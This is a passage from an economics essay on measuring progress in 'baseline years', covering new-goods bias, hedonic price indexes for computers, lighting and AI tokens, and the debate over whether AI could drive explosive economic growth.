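The corrections so far assume that money can make up for a missing good. Hicks's method puts a finite price on the absence of a new cereal, and Feenstra's formula puts a finite sum on the absence of all new goods together if the elasticity is above 1. The sum grows very fast as the elasticity approaches 1. With 20% of spending on new goods and an elasticity of 1.1, the missed growth equals about 113 baseline years. At an elasticity of 1 or below, the formula gives no answer because no amount of the old goods could make up for losing the new ones.

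A comparison by the economic historian Brad DeLong shows how this can happen. He took prices from the 1895 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, an American mail-order company, and calculated how many hours an average worker had to work to buy each item in 1895 and in 2000. A bicycle took 36 times as many hours in 1895 as in 2000, a Steinway piano took about 2.2 times as many, and a silver teaspoon took slightly fewer. Measured in baseline years of 2% growth, those 105 years contained 181 years of progress in bicycles, 40 in pianos, and slightly less than zero in teaspoons.

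The goods compared so far were in both catalogues, but an 1895 buyer could not order a course of antibiotics at any price, so there is no ratio of hours to convert into years. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died in 1836 of an infection that even twice his fortune could not have cured.

One response, proposed by William Nordhaus, is to find the *reservation income*, the income people would need without the new good to be as content as they are now. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, argues that for some goods this income does not exist. He imagines a society whose only good is horses. More horses make its members happier, but only up to a limit, and he thinks a middle-class American today is above that limit. If so, no number of horses would compensate that American for losing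 everything else.

The fair comparison gives everyone a million horses, so that the person in question is still middle class. A man who alone had a million horses might feel like Genghis Khan, and that pleasure might compensate for a lot, but Trammell argues that it comes from having more than other people.

His model makes the limit explicit. A person spends an amount C equally on N goods that each cost the same, and gets less and less from each extra unit of any one of them. Total satisfaction is

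$$U=\frac{N}{\gamma-1}\left[1-\left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly people tire of having more of the same good. However large C becomes, satisfaction never passes N/(γ−1), so only new goods can raise the ceiling.

When γ = 2, a person with an income of 10 and one unit's width of goods (N = 1) has a satisfaction of 0.9, and the ceiling with those goods is 1. If inventors widen the range of goods by 10% and income stays the same, satisfaction rises to 0.979. Reaching that level with the old goods alone would take an income of about 48, so the widening counts as 79 baseline years. If the range widens by 20%, satisfaction rises to about 1.06, which no income could have achieved with the old goods. The number of years becomes infinite when the range has widened by just under 13%, and is undefined beyond that.

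The result depends on whether new goods are that hard to replace with old ones, and Trammell accepts that many are not. A loaf twice the size gives people nothing that two old loaves could not, and most new cereals are probably more like the larger loaf than like antibiotics. In his model, N includes only goods that are different enough to raise the ceiling.

Trammell offers some indirect evidence that such goods matter. People who avoid risky investments seem to value extra money much less once they have plenty, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if extra money would still be worth a lot to them then. Economists have struggled to fit both facts into one model. New goods would explain both, because people would have a reason to want money later even if they had little use for more of it today. Trammell acknowledges rival explanations, such as people growing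 used to a higher standard of living or wanting to keep up with their neighbours. In the abstract of his later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he adds that standard growth models "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth" because they ignore new products.

### Whether "years" stays defined

If income can't measure the gain from new goods, a measure that doesn't involve the prices of particular goods might. Trammell and Jones use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If people pay $1,370 on average to remove a risk of one in ten thousand, the value is $13.7 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. People want to stay alive to enjoy what the world offers, including its goods, so the amount they will pay reflects those goods without anyone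 having to list them.

The value of a statistical life is the worth of a person's remaining life divided by the worth to them of one more dollar. The second part also changes over time, but people's saving decisions reveal how fast. This gives

$$g_W = g_{VSL} + \rho - i$$

where g_W is the growth of lifetime welfare, g_VSL the growth of the value of a statistical life, ρ the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and i the interest rate. On this measure, lifetime welfare in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with about a doubling on the conventional approach.

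This baseline is still very unreliable. In Trammell and Jones's main calculation, growth averages 2.3% a year from 1940 to 2024 but −0.5% a year since 1980, and a year of negative growth can't serve as a unit of progress. The choice of interest rate matters just as much, since each extra point on it takes a point off growth. If an AI boom raised welfare by 10% in a year according to the main calculation, that would be 4.3 baseline years. It would be 6.9 if the interest rate were one point higher throughout, and more than 20 if it were two points higher. If the rate were four points above the Treasury bill rate, welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940.

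The other way to keep years as the unit is to compare the AI years with a baseline that has new goods of its own. Date matching estimates when people would have lived as well as they do now if AI had not contributed. This only requires ranking one way of life against another, so it does not matter that no income in 1895 would have been enough to live as well as people do now. But the baseline is imaginary, so a forecaster has to guess which goods it would have contained.

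New goods do not distort a GDP-based count of compressed years if AI speeds up progress without changing its path. The growth of a chained index between two points depends on the route the economy takes, not on how quickly it travels. If AI brought about the same inventions in the same order at ten times the speed, measured growth would be ten times as fast. The gains that the statistics miss would also arrive ten times as fast, so the bias would cancel, and the count of baseline years would be right as long as statisticians kept up. Trammell considers a version of this in which robots do everything at 100 times human speed and deliver the next thousand years of progress in ten. He points out that measured growth would be 100 times today's rate only if growth without the robots would have kept its current pace for a thousand years.

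AI might also change how research is divided among goods. Trammell's simplest example assumes that research on one good doesn't help with any other. If researchers concentrate on a single good, its output grows by 5% a year, and if they spread their effort over n goods, the output of each grows by 5/n% a year. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research and the world uses it to develop twice as many goods. The output of each good then grows as fast as before, so the rate multiple measured by GDP is 1, although people have twice as many kinds of goods.

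Real GDP can grow at a constant rate even if every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Trammell builds a model in which this happens to one good after another, and people always spend their money on the goods that are still scarce. Books are his example. Anyone can now have as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but spending has moved to new books. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) reaches a related result with a constant number of new goods per year. In that model, GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people buy.

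Even an ideal version of the GDP-B experiments would leave real GDP path-dependent. Trammell says that a perfect survey of what people would pay for each new good would fully correct the bias described by Hicks, but not this problem. An analyst who counts the years in an AI boom therefore has to say whether the baseline is a slower version of the same history or a different one with other inventions. In the second case, two careful people can rank the boom and the baseline differently.

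## Adjusting for quality

Entirely new goods are hard to price because nothing came before them, but a faster computer or a better language model has a predecessor with a price. An analyst can compare the two if there is a way to separate what buyers pay for the improvement from a change in the price itself.

Statisticians usually use the *matched-model* method. They record the price of the same product at two dates and ignore products that were on sale at only one of them. Because the product hasn't changed, any change in its price doesn't reflect a change in quality. This works well when sellers cut the prices of old models as better ones arrive, but it fails when they leave old prices alone and launch the better model at about the same price. The new model enters the index only in its second period, so the index misses the gain in value that buyers got when it launched.

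Suppose these are all the computers on sale in a small market, with speeds given relative to computer A.

| Computer | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $400 | not on sale |
| B | 2 | $600 | $570 |
| C | 4 | $900 | not on sale |
| D | 8 | not on sale | $700 |
| E | 16 | not on sale | $900 |

Only B was on sale in both years, so a matched-model index shows a 5% fall. The average price (the geometric mean) rose by 18%, from $600 to $711, because the computers on sale in year 2 were mostly faster. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in the notebook computer market, where the average selling price rose because buyers moved to better models.

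### Reading the price change from a regression

The *hedonic* method treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what each one adds to the price. A standard version is

$$\ln p_{it} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k z_{ik} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here p is the price of product i at date t, z_ik is the amount of characteristic k in product i, and ε is what the equation does not explain. The regression uses every product at every date it was on sale, including products that appear only once, and finds the β and δ that fit best. Each β is the extra price for one more unit of a characteristic. Each δ is the price difference between dates that remains after accounting for the characteristics, so it measures the change in the price of a product of constant quality.

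For the five computers, with speed measured in doublings, β is 0.223 and δ is −0.203. Each doubling of speed adds 25% to the price, and a computer of any given speed cost 18% less in year 2. The result is easy to check, because the change in δ always equals the change in the average log price minus the value of the change in average quality:

$$0.169 - 0.223 \times 1.67 = -0.203$$

If buyers spent the same total on computers in both years, their real purchases rose by the equivalent of about 10 baseline years of growth at 2% a year. The matched-model index gives a rise of 2.6 baseline years, and the average price implies a fall of 8.6.

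This version of the method assumes that speed is worth the same in both years, but here each doubling of speed added 50% to the price in year 1 and only about 16% in year 2. Fitting a separate line to each year shows that a computer of speed 2 became 7% cheaper, while one of speed 6.3 became 40% cheaper, although nobody sold a computer that fast in year 1. The gap between these two estimates resembles the one between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, and analysts reduce it in the same way, by re-estimating over short, overlapping periods.

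### The price of light

For a few goods, a single characteristic nearly describes what people buy, so the analyst can divide the price by the amount of that characteristic. The best-known example is Nordhaus's (1996) study of lighting, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*. He chose light because illumination itself has not changed, although the devices that produce it have, and he built a price series going back to Babylonian times.

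His unit was the lumen-hour, the light that a source of one lumen gives in an hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens. He needed to know how much light each device gave and what its fuel cost. He then expressed the cost in hours of work, as DeLong did when comparing catalogue prices, so he didn't need a general price index covering thousands of years.

Nobody had recorded the light output of the oldest devices, so Nordhaus measured it himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter until the fire went out three hours later. He then filled a Roman oil lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the fire. Before the lamp test, he had tracked down economic data from ancient Babylon, according to the radio station WFDD.

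Human Progress gives his estimates of the work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in a little under an hour. The last column converts each fall into baseline years at 2% a year.

| Date | Hours of work per 1,000 lumen-hours | Baseline years since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic | 58 | |
| 1800 | 5.4 | 120 |
| 1900 | 0.22 | 162 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 | 379 |

Lighting therefore made about 541 baseline years of progress in the 192 calendar years between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus compared his series with a traditional one and found that traditional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 19th century. That error equals 344 to 373 baseline years, so a traditional index would have shown fewer than 200 baseline years of progress. Such an index follows the price of candles, then kerosene, then electricity,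 and generally does not count the extra light people get when they switch from one to the next.

The error also changes the baseline for any future claim of compressed progress. Suppose AI helped make light ten times cheaper in one year. That would be 41 years of progress in lighting at the pace of Nordhaus's series since 1800, but between 113 and 133 years at the pace of a traditional index.

Nordhaus's series also depends on which light source he priced. In 1992 it switches from a filament bulb, which produced about 14 lumens per watt in 1990, to a compact fluorescent bulb, which produced about 68. This switch accounts for nearly 80 of the 379 baseline years in the last row, although most homes still used filament bulbs. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* describes a series that instead averages the prices of different light sources, weighted by how much light people got from each. This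 average measures what the typical household paid for light, rather than the price of light from the best available bulb.

*The long run demand for lighting* separately estimates that the real price of lighting in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, and that people used 40,000 times as much of it. Nordhaus's series shows a 45,000-fold fall, but he measured the price against wages, which rose much faster than other prices.

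Even a correction this large hardly affects measured growth of the whole economy. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate that the world has spent about 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years. Weighted by that share, the 344 to 373 missing years add about 2.5 to 2.7 baseline years to total output over two centuries. The same post calculates that better lighting since Babylon has made people "90% richer", but its figures imply about 9%.

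Measuring light in lumens leaves out some of its benefits. In their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, which contains Nordhaus's study, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) point out that electric light also saved the time people spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and let them read or work in the evening. A bigger limitation is that most goods have no equivalent of the lumen. Ten weak answers from a language model, for example, don't add up to a good one the way ten dim lamps can add up to a bright one.

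### Price indexes for AI services

AI companies charge business customers by the token, which is roughly a word fragment. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) has the most careful index of these prices, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, largely from archived pricing pages. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, then regressed log price on capability and month in overlapping 13-month windows.

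From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7%. The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. So all of the quality-adjusted fall came from better models arriving at similar prices, as in the computer example.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when the panel first included cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Prices of existing models barely changed in those months, so a matched-model index captured almost none of the fall. The hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

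Zhu used posted prices, which can move differently from what businesses pay. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. But the share of use going to the most advanced models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Part of the 41% fall therefore reflects buyers choosing weaker models, so it overstates the fall in price at constant quality.

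Official statisticians have done less. Zhu reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, with no hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index. Its staff have tried hedonic models for cloud computing, but only as an exploration. The OECD's quality-adjusted indicator, which covers several kinds of AI model, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or nearly 60% a year.

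### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

A model usually scores higher with a larger budget per answer, because it can reason for longer. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its cost. An analyst can track either the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score or the highest score achievable on a fixed budget.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did both, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, then regressed the log of that cost on the model's score and the date. This is a hedonic regression with one characteristic. The table leaves out models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard science questions, AIME of competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified of software repairs.

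| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score (90% interval) | Yearly gain in score, ignoring cost | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The gains are measured in log odds, a scale on which a score of 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. On GPQA-Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as the scores alone suggest. A claim of two years' progress in one year, based on the scores alone, could shrink to about one year's progress if spending did not rise comparably in the baseline period. Cost mattered much less on the other two benchmarks.

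Meanwhile, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one.

The same thing happens with individual questions. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, compares costs on questions that models could answer perfectly both before 2026 and since July 2026. The median cost of a perfect answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models could now answer perfectly. The cost for any single question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

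Costs also fall at different rates for different levels of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Zhu reports that Epoch AI's estimates for different thresholds range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. A later Epoch AI study, which counted the tokens needed to complete a task, estimated that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

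These declines are far faster than Zhu's 40% a year (a 1.7-fold fall). The threshold studies follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given performance level, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale. That difference explains at most part of the gap, because the cheapest price in Zhu's own data fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Most of the other estimates also cover earlier years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

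Threshold studies also cannot price a performance level that no earlier model could reach at any cost, because the first model to reach it is in effect a new good.

### The same sector at 10% and at 3,754%

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, applied the fixed-capability approach to the whole US AI sector. They grouped models by performance tier instead of by name, took the lowest price in each tier and chained the monthly changes with the Fisher formula. The price per token fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, and adjusting for this lowered the estimated annual fall to 94%, or 16-fold.

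They estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025 and assume that half the computing power went to running models and half to developing them. The table uses 142% as the growth in spending on running models and deflates it by each index. The periods don't match exactly, so the rows show how much the result depends on the index and are not competing estimates for 2025.

| How the price is measured | Price change in a year | Real growth | Baseline years at 2% |
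|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's steepest index per completed task | +120% | 10% | 5 |
| Average posted price | +7% | 126% | 41 |
| Matched models | −7% | 160% | 48 |
| Computing power alone | −23% | 214% | 58 |
| Zhu's main hedonic index | −40% | 304% | 70 |
| Zhu's fastest hedonic estimate | −59% | 490% | 90 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | 3,754% | 184 |

The first row is very weak evidence. Zhu tried three versions of the index per task, and they gave conflicting results even on whether the price rose or fell. The number of tokens each model uses per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The last row also depends on a strong assumption, that the cheapest model in each tier represents what people bought. If many customers stayed with more expensive models, they gained less than the index implies.

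Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production, including the development of new models, grew by about 2,270% in 2025. Other businesses use most of this output as an input, so it does not pass directly into GDP. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the improvements had fed fully into final goods, US growth would have been about 4 percentage points higher in 2025, equivalent to two extra years of growth at the baseline rate. They call this an upper bound.

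### What buyers pay for and what they get

A regression adjusts only for the characteristics that the analyst includes. If the equation contains only benchmark scores, but models also became more reliable or quicker to respond, part of the improvement appears in the date terms as a price rise, and the estimated price fall is too small. If companies saved money by making their services worse in ways that benchmarks don't measure, the estimated fall is too large.

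Machine learning can reduce the analyst's freedom to choose which product characteristics to measure. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to extract characteristics from the descriptions and photographs of clothes sold by Amazon in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*. Their models explained 80% to 90% of the variation in the prices of items held back for testing.

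A characteristic can predict price well without being an improvement. Bresnahan and Gordon imagine buyers who pay extra for low hemlines when they come into fashion and for high hemlines a few years later. An index that counted both changes as gains in quality would show progress every time the fashion changed, even if nobody ended up better off.

Buyers may also pay for quality that brings them little benefit. Bresnahan and Gordon argued in 1996 that more complex software used up much of the growth in computer speed and memory, and that the resulting refinements mattered far less to the average user than the first spreadsheets and word processors. The usual reply is that a hedonic regression gives weight only to what people will pay for. This reply works when people buy speed because they want it, but not when new software forces them to buy faster machines to do the same work. Longer answers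 from AI models raise a similar problem, since buyers pay for every token whether or not the extra reasoning helps.

Prices also include profit margins. If competition forces sellers to accept lower margins, the index falls without any technical advance. Buyers still gain, so the fall belongs in a measure of living standards, but a measure of technology has to exclude it. Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no single company can charge much above cost. The price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models, close to the 5.3-fold fall for all models. On AIME, the price fell 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models, so falling margins may explain a good part of the overall decline, although the intervals overlap. After also allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach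 and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

Firms with market power also tend to sell products that have no close substitutes. Bresnahan and Gordon note that for such products, some new-goods bias remains even after adjusting for quality.

For AI, the most serious doubt is whether benchmark scores represent usefulness. Korinek and McKelvey accept that this link is uncertain, and their 94% figure depends on it. Zhu tested part of the link by checking whether models released in different years did unexpectedly well on particular benchmarks given their overall capability, which can happen when the questions leak into training data. Six of the nine linking benchmarks Zhu could test this way showed the pattern.

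Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it roughly halved the estimated value of extra capability and lowered the fastest estimate of the price fall from 59% a year to 32%. This is an example of Lewis's objection that AI scores put models in the right order but distort the gaps between them. A hedonic index multiplies those gaps by a price, so errors in the gaps carry over into the index.

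The obvious remedy is to measure quality by how well models do work that people pay for. Zhu's data include two benchmarks built for that purpose, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but they cover only 11 and 12, respectively, of the 782 models with capability estimates.

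## Checking a claim of explosive growth

Many forecasts about AI give a growth rate instead of a number of years. The boldest predict *explosive growth*, usually defined as world output growing by 30% or more in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts the normal rate since 1900 at about 3%. You can convert between growth rates and years of progress if you know the speaker's baseline growth rate.

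### Converting growth rates into years

A century of progress in a decade requires growth of 22% a year if a baseline year is 2% growth in GDP per person, but only about 10.5% a year if it is 1% growth in TFP. Both rates are below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so a person can forecast a century of progress in a decade and still deny that growth will be explosive. One year of 30% growth equals about 13 baseline years at 2%, or about 9 at 3%, the normal growth rate of total world output.

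| Growth in one year | Baseline years at 2% | Baseline years at 3% | Calendar years needed for a century at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 21 |
| 15% | 7.1 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 22% | 10.0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 13.2 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 35 | 23 | 2.9 |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise forecasters to estimate how rich people will be first, then work out the growth rate. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of only 4.7% a year, which compresses 35 years of baseline growth into 15. Making people ten times as rich in that time would take growth of 16.6% a year and compress 116 baseline years. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would choose much lower growth rates if they forecast this way.

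A testable claim also needs a baseline for measuring growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output in one year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster does not count. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager with a similar rule. MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and another bettor, so they break even on average if the chance of such a year is 20%.

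### Technology without growth, and growth without technology

Technology can advance quickly without much effect on GDP. Most theorems are never sold, many AI services are free, and spending tends to move towards whatever improves slowly. There is also a delay, which can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies, because firms have to retrain staff and redesign work before they benefit. Accountants treat this spending as a running cost instead of an investment, so measured productivity falls before it rises. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that TFP in 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if such investments were counted. The difference is about 15 baseline years of TFP growth.

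GDP can also jump when technology has hardly changed, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not its models are ever useful. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the American data-centre boom will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. If otherwise idle American workers and factories supplied all of it, GDP would be about 3.6% higher during the boom. That gain is a little under two baseline years of growth in total, and it would disappear when construction stopped.

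### The case for an explosion

Davidson's longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), starts from history. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more tools and more ideas. Each of these raised output again, so growth accelerated. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and higher output stopped producing more workers. If AI systems could do people's jobs, investors could add workers as easily as machines, and the feedback between output and workers would return.

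Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this feedback. Let output be Y = A·K^κ, where A is technology and K is everything investors can build, including AI workers. Technology improves according to the idea production function, in which λ measures crowding among researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}+\kappa>1$$

Data from Bloom and colleagues imply that λ/β is about 0.32 for the US economy. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, κ is 1. Doubling K then multiplies output by about 2.5 once the extra research has improved technology, and investors can spend the larger output on a bigger expansion. The condition holds for any κ above 0.68, so it can hold even with substantial diminishing returns in production.

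Explosive growth might not even need better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that simply building more AI workers and machines would raise growth above 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000$$

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of income that people save. They put c at about $15,000, using chip prices from 2023 and a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Saving 20% of income would then be enough, which Western countries have often managed. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, c is $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. At the rate chip prices were falling, that tenfold difference amounts to a delay of about eight years.

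If copying workers raised GDP by 30% in a year, that year would count as 13 baseline years measured by GDP and none measured by TFP. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that it may be hard to raise consumption per person this way, since people would need something new to buy.

Their remaining argument concerns a single large jump in output. Suppose AI does most tasks almost for free, and all the workers and machines it replaces move to the remaining tasks. If those tasks make up a tenth of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises 100-fold. Even one such jump would mean explosive growth unless it took several decades.

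*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in separate sectors and describes two feedback loops. Advances in one research sector speed up others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere make output grow without limit within six years (a *singularity*).

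Estimates of the probability of explosive growth differ widely. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and the other gives 10% to 20%.

### The case against

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) use the Baumol effect to argue that tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

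Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and use them to forecast growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they call heroic. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

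Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18%, or about 8 baseline years. Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold jump from nearly the same arithmetic because they move all workers and machines to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti keep them in their current tasks. The table applies both assumptions to the same cases.

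| Share of the economy AI cannot do | Elasticity between tasks | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| One tenth | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The size of the jump therefore depends on how easily workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse, and on how much work AI cannot do at all. Annual growth also depends on how quickly the jump happens. A 1.8-fold rise spread over ten years adds only about 6 percentage points a year to growth.

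The two sides also disagree about the elasticity, though both numbers could be right. Erdil and Besiroglu think values below about a third are probably implausible, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu's range comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, while the 0.3 describes how easily one task replaces another. Firms can automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

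Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion, but they think it requires five things to happen together. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it automates, and someone must buy the output and invest in producing it. AI must also automate research, and cyberattacks using AI must not destroy much of the gain. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation. Even at 4% to 5%, each calendar year would contain more than two baseline years of growth.

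Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers and software) and other inputs is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years.

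Nordhaus checked several implications of this model. The evidence that capital easily replaces labour was ambiguous. Productivity growth was not accelerating, capital was not growing faster than output, and there was no sign that mismeasurement of computers had hidden a broad surge in industries outside information technology. However, capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. In the model, growth reaches 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the rate that share was rising in the data, this was about a century away.

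Jones and Tonetti's figures give a similar answer for more recent years. Capital's share in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace it would take another 97 years to reach 80%. But a linear projection works poorly for a process that accelerates, and a sudden improvement in AI could make past trends irrelevant. The tests are therefore better at showing that no explosion has begun than at predicting when one might begin.

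### Is the dispute about the world or the measure?

If two sides would still disagree about whether growth is explosive after agreeing on how much of every good the economy makes each year, they disagree about how to measure growth.

The cost of an AI worker, the speed of automation and the ease with which people change jobs are facts about the world. Whether copying existing AI workers counts as progress depends on whether progress means GDP or TFP. The dispute over spending on automated goods involves both fact and measurement, because what people buy affects growth partly through a chained index, which gives less weight to goods that take up less of people's budgets. The 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition also depends on measurement. If official figures missed some past technological progress, research was more productive than they show, and explosive growth is easier to reach.

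Four choices about the measure can change the answer by a large amount.

**Consumption or total output.** Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 80 of it. Output then grows by 30% in a year, but the share invested rises from 20% to 40% to pay for chips and power stations, so consumption falls to 78. The year contains 13 baseline years of progress measured by total output, but consumption falls by more than one baseline year's growth. GDP also includes spending that only replaces worn-out equipment, which matters when chips last just a few years.

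Whether growth looks explosive can depend on whether output is measured with chained or fixed price weights. In Whelan's calculation, US output grew by 37.4% in 1998 at fixed 1970 prices, which would count as explosive growth, although nobody noticed any at the time.

**The deflator for computing.** The estimates of real growth in AI services ranged from 10% to 3,754% a year, depending on the price index. With the index behind the highest figure, total growth would pass 30% if AI services reached only about 7% of final spending and kept growing at 3,754%, while everything else grew by 2%. With Zhu's main hedonic index, AI services would need to reach about 18% of final spending. The choice of index matters much less for imported data-centre equipment, because GDP subtracts imports, so an error in their price largely cancels out.

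Counting free services would raise measured growth, but they would have to be extremely valuable to make ordinary growth explosive. The highest GDP-B estimate of Facebook's contribution to growth was 0.11 percentage points a year, and raising growth from 2% to 30% would take about 250 times as much.

Measuring a physical quantity, such as energy use, avoids all four choices. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, one side wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak by 2043. But energy use might barely rise in an economy that grew mostly by processing information, because computing has become much more efficient. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers.

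### What the data show in late 2026

So far, AI's clearest effect on American GDP has been through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but companies imported about three quarters of it. The boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, equivalent to eight weeks of normal growth. The effect was 0.6%, or a little under four months of growth, when the simulation included the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

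These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI. Furman believes such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in the following year would be about half a percentage point lower, according to the same model.

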